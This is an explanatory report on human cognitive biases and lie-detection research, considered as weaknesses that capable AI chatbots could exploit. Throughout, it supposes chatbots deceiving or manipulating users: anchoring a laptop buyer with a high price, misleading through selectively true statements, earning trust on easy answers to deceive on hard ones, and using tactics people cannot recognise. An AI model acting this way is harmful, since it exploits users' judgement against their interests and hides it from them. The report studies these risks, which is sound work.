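# Human cognitive biases as vulnerabilities in dealings with highly capable AI systems

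## What is a cognitive bias, and when does it become a vulnerability?

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure from a stated standard of good judgement, such as the rules of probability or the principle that a choice should not depend on how the options are worded. Psychologists have documented these biases since the early 1970s, and advertisers, political campaigners and governments have made use of the findings. Large language models, the machine-learning systems behind chatbots, are a newer way to do so. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by these models, points out that developers train them on far more text than any person reads in a lifetime, including instruction in persuasion. A chatbot can also hold a separate conversation with every user, and it may serve the company that runs it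 better than it serves the user.

Human judgement fails in regular ways, and two worries about capable AI systems start from this fact. The first is that a system might mislead people with a strategy they have never encountered, and the psychology of judgement may give reason to think they would miss it. The second is that a system that knows far more than its users about a subject, and perhaps about the users themselves, could put them at the mercy of the system or its operator. Regular errors alone are not enough to support either worry, because most biases, most of the time, are of no use to anyone.

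### Two experiments

The modern study of biases began with the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In their 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*, they proposed that people estimate uncertain quantities with a few heuristics, mental shortcuts that give a quick and usually adequate answer. They compared these to the way people judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks. This works because distant objects do look more blurred than near ones, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. Anyone who knows the weather can therefore predict the direction of the error.

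Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration concerns anchoring, the tendency of a starting number to pull later estimates toward it. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Although the number had no bearing on the question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust, but stop adjusting too soon.

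Relevant information can also act as an anchor. In the same article, they describe giving high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had complete and true information, and only the order differed.

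Describing the same options differently can also reverse people's choice between them, which is called a framing effect. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which the wording sets, and that they tend to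 play safe with gains and gamble to avoid losses.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation

Researchers do not agree on what to call the different ways another party can use such regularities. In the rest of this report, *persuasion* means any attempt to change beliefs or choices by communication, honest or not. *Deception* means causing someone to hold a false belief in pursuit of a goal other than the truth. *Manipulation* means influence that works by hiding its aim or bypassing the person's own weighing of reasons.

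Suppose a shop sells washing machines through a chatbot. If the chatbot sets out the running costs of two machines and explains why the more expensive one is cheaper over ten years, that is honest persuasion, because the customer can check the sums and reject them. If it says only one machine is left when the warehouse holds forty, that is deception. If it says nothing false but always shows an absurdly expensive machine first so that the next one looks reasonable, that is manipulation, because the customer would probably not accept having just seen a higher price as a reason to pay more.

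Jones and Bergen instead class deception as one kind of manipulation. Separating the two helps account for the third shop assistant, against whom a fact-checker is no help. Jones and Bergen do allow for that case, and they add that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, citing the selective use of facts as an example.

They also avoid the dispute among philosophers over whether a language model has the beliefs and intentions that words like "deceive" seem to require. They look at behaviour instead, and call deception *strategic* when a system can produce true output, and does so when instructions or rewards favour it, but produces misleading output when instructions or rewards favour that. Researchers can test for this without settling what, if anything, the system believes.

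### From bias to vulnerability

A vulnerability, in the sense that matters here, is a predictable feature of someone's judgement that another party can use against that person's interests without being noticed. A bias turns into one when five conditions hold together:

1. The error is predictable, at least in its direction.
2. Another party knows of it.
3. That party can reach it through the channel it has.
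4. That party gains by using it.
5. The target does not notice.

Tversky and Kahneman report a case that predates chatbots and meets all five, or very nearly. During a debate over whether shops could pass the cost of card payments on to customers, representatives of the credit-card industry asked that any price difference be labelled a "cash discount" rather than a "credit-card surcharge". Customers pay the same amount under either label, but they see a surcharge as a loss and a forgone discount as a missed gain. Because losses weigh more, they accept forgoing a discount more readily than paying a surcharge. The industry knew which label suited it, and customers at the till see only the label that was chosen.

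Suppose someone who hasn't bought a laptop for six years asks a retailer's chatbot what to get. The chatbot accurately describes a $2,400 laptop, says it is more than most people need, and recommends one for $1,300, although an $800 laptop would have met the customer's needs.

The direction of the error is predictable, because anchoring pulls estimates towards the first number, but its size is less certain. If the buyer's idea of a reasonable price moved by the same share as the estimates in the wheel experiment, opening at $2,400 instead of $900 would raise that price by about $550. This figure is only an illustration, because most people know more about laptop prices than about the membership of the United Nations.

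Anchoring has been described in print for half a century, but a retailer can exploit it without having heard of it. A retailer who tries several opening lines and keeps whichever sells most will end up leading with the expensive laptop. Online marketers have long used this sort of trial and error, and Jones and Bergen expect it to work quickly for language models too.

A text channel is enough to deliver an anchor, which is just a number in a sentence. A chatbot cannot use some other influences on choice, such as the placing of food at eye level in a cafeteria. But it does control which options the user hears about, in what order and under what description, and Jones and Bergen note that it can hold an argument back until it has learnt enough about the user to present it well.

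Gain is the condition that separates the retailer's chatbot from one run by a consumer association with nothing to sell. If the association's chatbot also mentioned the $2,400 machine first, the buyer's estimate would shift just as much. That would be unfortunate, but nobody would be exploiting the bias.

Under the fifth condition, the buyer sees the number, just as the participants in 1974 watched the wheel turn, but does not notice its effect on their own estimate. Noticing that effect would not necessarily undo it, but a buyer who is suspicious of the opening price can at least check another shop.

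### Sound rules and hostile settings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected for decades to treating human judgement as a collection of faults. He considers a heuristic sound to the extent that it fits the environment in which people use it, which he calls ecological rationality. In his view, many supposed biases are good rules that look foolish because experimenters test them outside the setting where they work or judge them by the wrong standard.

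In an ordinary market, an asking price carries information about what a thing is worth, and a buyer who ignored it would do worse. Similarly, in a 1985 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people took the range of answers on a questionnaire as a hint about what is normal. Asked how much television they watched, some ticked an answer on a scale running from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", others on a scale that started at "up to two and a half hours". Fewer people on the low scale reported watching more than two and a half hours. Using the range as a hint is sensible if whoever wrote the questionnaire knew the subject and meant no harm.

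Tversky and Kahneman conceded much of the point from the start. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes heuristics as "usually effective", and in 1981 they allowed that acting on the first available frame can be justified by the effort it saves. Part of the dispute is therefore about emphasis, but not all of it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), which surveys the field for people who assess catastrophes, describes a test that Tversky and Kahneman ran using a die with four green faces and two red. Students picked a sequence of colours and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls. Of 125 students, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, although the first sequence contains the second and so cannot be more likely. It is hard to think of a natural setting in which that choice would make sense.

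The more important reply here is compatible with Gigerenzer's account. A rule that fits its environment protects people only as long as nobody with opposed interests shapes that environment. Whoever writes the questionnaire, for example, can choose the scale. The availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, works well if the examples a person meets are a fair sample. Yudkowsky cites work by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who tallied reports of deaths in two newspapers and found that people's errors about the frequency of causes of death correlated at 0.85 and 0.89 with the papers' selective coverage. This could happen without any editor printing a falsehood, and presumably none intended to mislead. A chatbot makes a similar selection for a single user when it chooses which examples to mention. Truth bias, the tendency to judge messages honest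 more often than the evidence warrants, also depends on the environment, since it works well among mostly honest people.

This makes the problem worse in one respect. If biases were plain mistakes, the remedy would be to train people out of them, but nobody should want to train buyers to ignore prices.

### Which findings survived

The results of these experiments need checking case by case. Yudkowsky wrote in 2006 that researchers had already tried the obvious variations and found the results robust, but over the next decade many celebrated findings in psychology failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments.

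Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, did this for thirteen effects in a study now known as the Many Labs project. They gave the same short computer-based session to 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them American. The table gives their results for six of the effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

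| Effect | Original *d* | Replication *d* | Samples with a significant effect in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% |
| "Allow" against "forbid" in a question about speeches | 0.65 | 1.96 | 97% |
| Gain and loss framing (the disease problem) | 1.13 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Low and high answer scales (television) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 67% |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0% |
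| Currency priming | 0.80 | −0.02 | 3% |

The anchoring effect was very large. It can be compared only loosely with the original figure, because the earlier study had a different design, but there is no doubt about the effect. Klein and colleagues gave participants numbers that were clearly too high or too low before asking for the height of Mount Everest, the population of Chicago and two similar quantities. Participants might reasonably have taken such a number as a hint, unlike a number from a wheel. This difference hardly matters for the laptop buyer, since the chatbot's opening price also looks like a hint. The framing effect also replicated, at about half its original size.

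Both failures involve social priming, the idea that an incidental cue can shift people's attitudes without their noticing the connection. One study tested whether people became more politically conservative after estimating the time of day in photographs that contained an American flag. The other tested whether a faint image of $100 bills behind a questionnaire increased support for the existing social system. Two experiments are a small sample of a large literature, but several other well-known priming results have since failed too. The evidence is poor for hidden cues that work below awareness, which is how machine manipulation is popularly imagined. The effects that held up depend on things people can see, such as a number, a choice of verb or a range of answers, all of which can appear in a chat.

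Klein and colleagues also found that the size of an effect depended heavily on which effect it was and hardly at all on who took part or whether they did so in a laboratory or at home. A party who wants to use anchoring apparently does not need to know much about the target to predict its effect, at least within the mostly Western and educated populations that the project sampled.

### The dispute over nudges

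A bias that appears reliably in questionnaires may still have little effect on everyday choices. The largest body of evidence on whether biases affect such choices comes from studies of nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term, define a nudge as a way of presenting options that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. One example is enrolling people as organ donors unless they opt out. Most nudges are meant to help people, but a hostile party would use the same methods.

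In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled over 440 effect sizes from more than 200 studies of nudging and reported an average *d* of 0.43. Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, recounts that they saw signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and authors to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, and that a moderate correction for it lowered the average to 0.31. Critics thought the correction was too small. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over many models of how the bias might operate, and got 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found the low end of the distribution of effects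 missing, as one would expect if failures had gone unpublished. Mertens and colleagues replied, but on Dung's reading they contested none of the substantive criticisms.

Readers can easily take too much from the title of Maier and colleagues' paper, "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Their Bayes factor for the overall effect, which compares how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", was 0.95, meaning the data fit both about equally well. They found evidence against an effect for nudges that supply information, but the evidence on nudges that restructure the options was inconclusive. Effects also varied widely between nudges in nearly every category.

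A comparison by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, which Dung also describes, gives better evidence on the average effect. They obtained all 126 randomised trials run by two large American nudge units, so no failed trials were left out. The average effect was small but not zero, at 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in the published academic literature.

A typical nudge, designed once and applied to everybody, therefore has rather little effect, which counts against inferring from the wheel of fortune that a chatbot can talk people into any purchase. The evidence may be less reassuring about an adversary. Proponents of nudging want nudges to be easy to resist, but an adversary would not. An adversary could also use only the nudges that work, however weak the average one is, and a system that converses with millions of people can try a great many. On the other hand, Dung stresses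 how uncertain researchers still are about which nudges are highly effective, and Jones and Bergen cite studies in which tailoring messages to the recipient added only a little. The nudge literature cannot settle the question because its interventions did not respond to what people said. Experiments in which AI agents try to steer people's choices come closer.

### The bias blind spot

People learn little about their biases from experience, even after decades of seeing how their predictions turn out. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people don't naturally group their predictions by how confident they were and tally the results, so they wouldn't notice if only half of the things they felt 90% sure of came true. Framing effects are hard to notice because a person normally sees only one version of a choice. Expertise doesn't offer much protection either. Tversky and Kahneman observed that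 psychologists who conduct selection interviews often feel confident in their predictions even when they know the research showing how fallible such interviews are.

Those interviewers illustrate what Emily Pronin, a psychologist at Princeton, and her colleagues named the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in ourselves. When people read a description of a bias, they tend to agree that it is common and to rate themselves as less prone to it than the average person. Pronin's explanation is that we judge other people by what they do, but judge ourselves by looking inward for signs of bias. We find none because the mental shortcut left none. An honest person can therefore search their thoughts thoroughly and sincerely conclude that the first price they saw did not influence their judgment.

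Warning people about a bias may not help them avoid it. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski on hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. Participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Among those given only the information available beforehand, 24% thought precautions were called for. Among those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. The figure was 56% among those who knew about the flood and were explicitly instructed to avoid hindsight bias. A laptop buyer who has read about anchoring is in roughly the same position as this last group, and if they believe that opening prices sway only other people, they have no particular reason to look up a second price.

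## How well do people detect lies told by other people?

Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested how well people detect lies. They usually record people making true and false statements, play the recordings to other people, and ask which statements were lies.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 papers and reports of lie-detection experiments, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges did not know the speakers, had no special training or equipment, and had to decide on the spot. The typical statement lasted 52 seconds. On average, the judges got 54% right, where guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. The difference comes from truth bias. The judges called about 56% of the statements true, although in most of the studies exactly half were.

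No group seems to be reliably much better than average at detecting lies. The best group scored 73%, but Bond and DePaulo attribute this to chance, because the extreme results came from studies with few judgements. They do insist that the ability to detect lies is real. Cohen's *d* for telling lies from truths was about 0.4, larger than most effects in social psychology. Average accuracy can be only 54% with a *d* of this size because *d* compares the judges' small advantage over chance with the differences between judges, which are also small.

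Experience doesn't seem to help. The pool included 2,842 people whose work ought to make them better at detecting lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 19 studies experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts did no better (*d* = −0.025). Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which experienced detectives were no more accurate than students, but were more confident and more often mistook honest people for liars. Science News' *Lie defectives* covers a dispute about possible exceptions. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman maintain that a minority of therapists and police officers are very good at spotting the kind of lie they meet at work. Bond and DePaulo disagree, and have devised a correction for the measurement error in short tests, because a judge can score well on a short test by luck.

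Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested two explanations for why people detect lies so badly: that people look for the wrong signs, or that liars give off few useful signs. As Levine (2021) points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Hartwig and Bond found that people tend to rely more on the more informative signs. This favours the second explanation, and it means that teaching people better signs would not improve their accuracy much.

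A speaker's face is a particularly poor guide to whether they are lying. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who saw only silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who could also hear the speaker. Judges who read a transcript did about as well as those who listened or watched with the sound on, so a reader of text loses little by not seeing a face. Conversation seems to make people more trusting without making them more accurate. Judges who talked to the speaker themselves called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% among judges who watched the speaker talk to someone else. Vrij (2004) finds no real support for the claim that lies are easier to detect in friends or lovers than in strangers, although people become more confident that they can spot such lies as a relationship deepens.

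### Truth-default theory

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains these results with his truth-default theory, which he set out in a 2014 article. *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* (Targow, 2020), filed in a California murder appeal, reprinted the article.

Suppose a homeowner tells a prospective buyer that the cellar is dry. Normally the buyer believes him without considering whether he is honest. Levine calls this passive presumption of honesty the truth-default. It ends only when something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, odd behaviour, a statement that the listener already knows to be false, or a warning from someone else. If the buyer smells mould, for example, she suspends judgement and looks for evidence. She concludes that the owner lied if she finds enough, and otherwise goes back to believing him.

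Because an unsuccessful search restores the default, a deceiver who can make sure the search finds nothing is about as safe as one nobody suspected.

If Levine is right, the 54% figure overstates how well people detect lies in ordinary life, because researchers trigger suspicion by asking "was that a lie?" His favourite example comes from psychology laboratories, where research assistants often pose as fellow participants. The real participants almost never suspect it, and Levine puts their accuracy at detecting this deception near zero.

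Levine draws on Spinoza's idea that people accept a statement as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* by showing people true and false statements and sometimes interrupting them. When interrupted, people were more likely to mistake false statements for true ones, as one would expect if rejection comes second.

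*Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares truth-default theory with a rival explanation of truth bias, the adaptive lie detector account. On this account, people have no built-in default to belief. They use whatever clues they have, and when the clues are poor they rely on how common lying is in similar situations. Since most people are honest most of the time, they usually end up believing what they are told. The two accounts lead to many of the same predictions, but they differ for a new kind of speaker. On the adaptive lie detector account, people need some estimate of how often such a speaker misleads, and they may have nothing to base it on.

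### Why believing people usually pays

Levine, in *When to believe lies*, asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could presume honesty. People would have to check every piece of information before using it, and would get little else done. The default also makes people more accurate, provided that lies are rare. A judge's overall accuracy depends on the mix of truths and lies:

accuracy = (share of truths × 61%) + (share of lies × 47%)

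With the same skill, a person would judge about 60% of statements correctly if nine in ten were true, but if nine in ten were lies, the figure would fall to 48%, which is worse than chance.

People who act on a suspicion are wrong even more often. Suppose one statement in twenty is a lie, and someone judges 2,000 statements at the accuracy rates Bond and DePaulo found.

| | Judged a lie | Judged true |
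|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 1,900 truths | 741 | 1,159 |

The judge calls 788 statements lies and is right about 47 of them, or about 6%. Since 5% of all the statements were lies, the judge's verdict adds almost no information. Somebody who believed all 2,000 statements would be right 95% of the time, compared with 60% for the judge. Acting on the verdicts would still make sense if missing a lie did more than about 16 times as much harm as rejecting a truth, because the judge rejects roughly 16 truths for every lie caught. The harm might be that lopsided for someone buying a house with a flooded cellar, but it isn't for most of what people tell each other in a day.

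These figures assume that people call statements lies as readily in daily life as in a laboratory, which they surely do not. Bond and DePaulo add the more worrying qualification that liars can choose where to lie, and should prefer places where people are trusting. The average also hides how unevenly lying is spread. In the article that Targow reprinted, Levine argues that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. Believing everyone is a terrible policy for dealing with those few, even though it works well across the whole population.

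Telling people to be more suspicious leads them to accuse more people of lying but does little to help them tell who is lying. Levine describes experiments in which a warning about possible deception raised accuracy on lies and lowered it on truths by about as much. In Bond and DePaulo's comparison of studies, groups of judges that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (*r* = −0.53). *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews research finding that trusting people are more inclined to believe others but no worse at telling lies from truths. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020) goes further and reports that distrust made participants rate honest speakers as more deceitful than liars. Levine doubts this result, partly because the signs those participants relied on are uninformative and could not have pushed their ratings so far in the wrong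 direction.

### How lies come to light

People rarely discover lies just by watching the liar. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked people to recall a lie they had discovered and describe how they found out. Only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. Most had learnt the truth from other people, physical evidence or the liar's confession. Bond and DePaulo, summarising the study, note that discovery typically took days, weeks or even months.

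The wording of the question probably exaggerates the contrast, because "discovering" a lie implies having something like proof, and a nervous manner may have prompted the search for that proof. People asked what made them *suspect* a lie mention behaviour far more often. A more important limitation here is that Park and colleagues could only collect lies that had been discovered, and Stel and colleagues cite research suggesting that most everyday deceptions are never discovered.

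Levine argues that people detect lies much better than the laboratory figures suggest when they can ask questions, consider motives and check statements against facts. Jarrett (2014) reports that a team led by Levine objected that nearly all earlier research had made the person judging a passive observer, whereas a real interrogator asks strategic questions.

Lies are harder to detect when the deceiver also controls the evidence. The owner of the damp house can repaint the cellar wall, recommend a friendly surveyor and hold viewings in dry weather. This hides the physical evidence and biases one of the third parties, and he is unlikely to confess. A suspicious buyer who inspects the wall and reads the survey will find nothing wrong, and on Levine's account she will go back to believing him. She could still discover the damp through a source he did not choose, such as a neighbour, her own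 surveyor or a visit in wet weather. A person who asks a chatbot to confirm its own earlier answer, or who reads only the pages it recommends, is in the same position as a buyer who relies on the owner's surveyor.

A deceiver can have this advantage without faking anything, by deciding what the listener hears first. Targow used Levine's work to argue this about a trial in which the judge delayed the defence's opening statement until the prosecution had finished. In his view, jurors therefore heard the main prosecution witness without the context that might have made them doubt her answers. He was writing as an advocate, and nobody can say whether that jury would have decided differently. But his reasoning follows from the theory, because people can't check a statement against the facts unless they have the relevant facts at the time.

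### Misleading with true statements

The owner may not need to lie. If the buyer asks whether the cellar has a damp problem, he could reply, "We had the whole place replastered last spring." That is true, but he leaves out that the damp came back in the autumn, and the buyer concludes that the owner fixed the problem.

Steven McCornack's information manipulation theory, first published in 1992, explains how such answers work. It builds on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners interpret speakers on the assumption that they are cooperating. Listeners expect a speaker to give enough information, to say only what he believes, to keep to the point and to be clear. McCornack argues that a speaker can deceive by secretly breaking any of these expectations. An outright lie breaks the expectation that he says only what he believes. The owner's answer gives too little information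 and arguably strays from the point, since the buyer asked about damp and he told her about plaster. The buyer draws the false conclusion herself, because a cooperative speaker would have mentioned the plaster only if it had settled the matter.

Most of the ways people detect lies fail against this kind of deception. A fact-checker would confirm that the plasterer came last spring, and the invoice would make the owner look more honest. The owner has no invented story to keep straight. If the buyer confronts him later, he can say he never told her the cellar was dry, and she may wonder whether she misunderstood.

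In his theory, Levine treats lies and misleading truths as interchangeable. That is reasonable for the first step, because the listener believes the speaker either way, but less convincing for detection. He thinks that comparing statements with the facts and obtaining confessions expose most lies. The first method works best on a false statement, and the second works best on someone who can't deny having made one. Bond and DePaulo's 47% doesn't measure how often people notice that a selection of true facts is misleading, because it comes from experiments on telling lies from truths.

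A good question can help. If the buyer asks, "Has there been any damp since the replastering?", the owner has to admit it, lie or visibly dodge. But the buyer has to know enough about cellars to think of asking, which is less likely the less she knows compared with the owner.

### The case that people are not gullible

Some cognitive scientists think that accounts like Levine's make people sound much too easy to fool. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They reason that if speakers could mislead listeners at will, listeners would have evolved to ignore them, and communication would have died out. They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians don't consciously expect collisions, but they keep track of the people around them and step aside when necessary.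 Similarly, someone may accept nearly everything she hears while still monitoring it.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, developed the argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He contends that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising mostly fail to change minds, and that people lose more by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Some large-scale evidence is consistent with this. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging information online rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones. This is the reverse of truth bias. It is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to believe, but it makes sense if people become more skeptical when they expect falsehoods. Levine could answer that participants asked to rate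 an item's accuracy are no longer in their default state of belief.

Sperber and colleagues also question the evidence for automatic belief. They point out that Gilbert's participants read statements about things they knew nothing about and had no reason to care about, so they had little basis for vigilance. Sperber and colleagues could make the same objection about Levine's disguised research assistants, since a participant loses nothing by believing that the person in the next chair is another student.

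Both sides accept that people believe most of what they hear, that this is sensible, and that people can doubt when they have grounds. They disagree about whether people monitor what they hear before they have such grounds. For someone facing a skilled deceiver, it is more useful to ask what the monitoring consists of.

### Which checks need a human speaker?

Plausibility checking is one of several kinds of checking that Sperber and Mercier describe. People compare what they hear with what they already believe and resist what doesn't fit. This works the same way whoever or whatever is speaking, but it is limited by what the listener knows. A listener will resist a false claim about her own street but may not resist one about the chemistry of damp-proofing. A falsehood that agrees with what she already thinks will also pass the check.

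People also evaluate arguments, and are more willing to change their minds when given good reasons. This doesn't depend on the speaker being human either, and a chatbot that has to explain its answers gives its user more to examine than one that only states them. But a listener can only assess the reasons she is given, and an argument built from selected facts can be valid, as the owner's remark about the plaster shows.

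Judging the source is harder. People trust those who have been right before, and they can track a chatbot's accuracy too. But a person's record in one subject is evidence about their competence in related subjects, because we know roughly which human abilities go together. It is less clear that this inference works for a machine that answers a tax question well and then invents a reference. A company can also change the system overnight while keeping its name. Even a long record of accurate answers may be part of a deception. Bond and DePaulo suggest that the craftiest liars build a reputation by telling the truth about trivial matters, then use it to deceive when the stakes are high. Someone who can check only the easy answers could not tell an honest system from one that misleads her only on the hard ones.

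Checks on motive depend much more on the speaker being human. The buyer knows why a house owner might lie, because she can put herself in his place. In Levine's theory, an apparent motive is one of the main triggers of suspicion. A chatbot may serve the interests of the company that runs it, or it may have picked up some tendency in training that nobody intended. A user can't easily put herself in the place of either the company or the system. If she thinks that a machine wants nothing, she might reasonably conclude that it has no reason to mislead her, and she would then lack this trigger for suspicion.

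Accountability is another check on lying. Mercier emphasises that people keep track of who told them what and put less trust in those who have misled them. Bond and DePaulo likewise describe victims who shun a liar and warn others. The prospect of this keeps many speakers honest, which protects even listeners who can't detect lies. It works only if the speaker has something to lose and the victims eventually find out. A house owner may have a reputation in the town to protect, but a chatbot doesn't lose friends when a user stops trusting it, although its maker may lose a customer. With a chatbot, the second condition is harder to meet, because each user sees only her own conversation and may never learn that thousands of others received the same misleading answer.

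## Why would an unfamiliar strategy be harder to detect?

A house buyer who knows that sellers sometimes paint over damp can look for fresh paint. She doesn't have to judge the seller's character or understand the chemistry of plaster, because she knows the trick. An unfamiliar strategy, meaning a way of misleading someone that the target has neither met nor heard about, takes this advantage away. The argument that capable AI systems make this a serious danger goes as follows:

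1. People resist persuasion partly by recognising tactics they have learnt.
2. Human researchers compiled the list of known biases using stimuli they happened to think of, so the list may be incomplete.
3. A more capable searcher may find tactics that are not on the list.
4. Someone who meets such a tactic has nothing to recognise, and so is less likely to detect it.

A tactic can be unfamiliar to its target without being new to science. Most people have never read a psychology textbook, so a chatbot trained on hundreds of them could already use tactics that most of its users would not recognise. The claims that lists of known biases are incomplete and that a capable AI could search for others support the stronger conclusion that experts would not recognise the tactic either, so nobody could warn the public.

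### Learning to recognise persuasion

The claim that people resist persuasion by recognising tactics comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) objected that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics. They argued that people build up this knowledge over their lives and use it to cope with persuasion. Recognising a tactic changes what it means to the person hearing it. The first time a shopper hears "another customer is interested in this one", he takes it to mean that the item is popular. After hearing it in several shops, he takes it to mean only that the assistant wants to hurry him.

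Much of the evidence comes from advertising. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers and found that telling people content is sponsored increased their persuasion knowledge and resistance, and lowered their opinion of the brand. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a broader meta-analysis, reports that most results point in this direction but vary considerably. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) adds that researchers still need a better theory of why the effects occur, and that the findings apply mainly to traditional advertising.

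Readers who see a "sponsored" label learn that somebody is trying to persuade them, but not how. These studies are therefore better evidence that people resist persuasion when they recognise the *attempt* than that they must recognise the *tactic* to resist. The difference matters for chatbots because a user could know that a shop's chatbot is meant to sell her something without recognising the tactics it uses.

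An unfamiliar setting doesn't necessarily lower people's guard. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024) asked people to imagine choosing a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. Some saw a listing like those on the review site Yelp, and others heard or read a conversation in which the customer asked for the grade and didn't get it. People who met the omission in conversation rated the restaurant lower and were more likely to remember that the grade was missing. This also happened when the customer was talking to Google's voice assistant. Gurney and colleagues think people apply their ordinary understanding of conversation, in which a refusal to answer usually means something. But the customer in the study asked about the grade, and a chatbot can leave out facts that the user would never think to ask about.

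Unfamiliarity matters most for tactics that stop working once people recognise them, such as false claims of scarcity. If knowing about a bias gives little protection, as in the flood experiment, a tactic that exploits an unknown bias is not much more dangerous than one that exploits a familiar bias.

### Why suspicion cannot replace recognition

Someone who doesn't know what to look for could try being suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory helps assess this approach by measuring separately how well a person distinguishes lies from truths and how readily she calls something a lie.

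Suppose every statement gives a listener some impression of dishonesty, and that these impressions follow a bell curve. Lies give a stronger impression on average. The gap between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations, is the listener's sensitivity, written *d′*. She calls a statement a lie if the impression exceeds a threshold *c*, which we measure from the average truth. Then

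share of lies caught = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

share of truths wrongly called lies = Φ(−*c*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *d′* = 1, a neutral threshold is halfway between the two averages, at *c* = 0.5. The listener then catches Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the lies and wrongly rejects Φ(−0.5), or 31%, of the truths.

If a strategy gives no more impression of dishonesty than an honest statement does, *d′* = 0. With the same threshold, the listener still rejects 31% of the truths but now catches only 31% of the lies. Changing the threshold doesn't help:

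| Listener's threshold | Truths wrongly called lies | Lies caught if *d′* = 1 | Lies caught if *d′* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (*c* = 1.5) | 7% | 31% | 7% |
| Neutral (*c* = 0.5) | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| Suspicious (*c* = −0.5) | 69% | 93% | 69% |

A suspicious listener who can't tell lies from truths catches 69% of the lies, but she could do equally well by rejecting 69% of statements at random.

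A *d′* of 1 is high for ordinary lie detection, since the accuracy rates that Bond and DePaulo found correspond to a *d′* of about 0.2. People who judge strangers by how they sound therefore have little sensitivity to lose when a strategy is unfamiliar. The loss is greatest for those who had learnt what to look for, such as the buyer who knows about fresh paint.

Sensitivity can also fall below zero if someone designs a misleading statement to sound more honest than a typical true one. At a *d′* of −0.5, the listener with a threshold of 0.5 would catch only 16% of the lies while rejecting 31% of the truths. She would do better to reverse her judgments, but she has no way of knowing this.

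### Is the list of biases complete?

Researchers on heuristics and biases did not search systematically for errors in human judgement. Someone thought of a problem that might catch people out, gave it to participants, often students, and published the result if it worked. Typically each participant answered once, in a few minutes. This method would miss errors that appear only over weeks of conversation, only when several influences combine, or only in people with a trait that nobody thought to measure. The list of known biases has grown a great deal since 1974, so it was certainly incomplete then.

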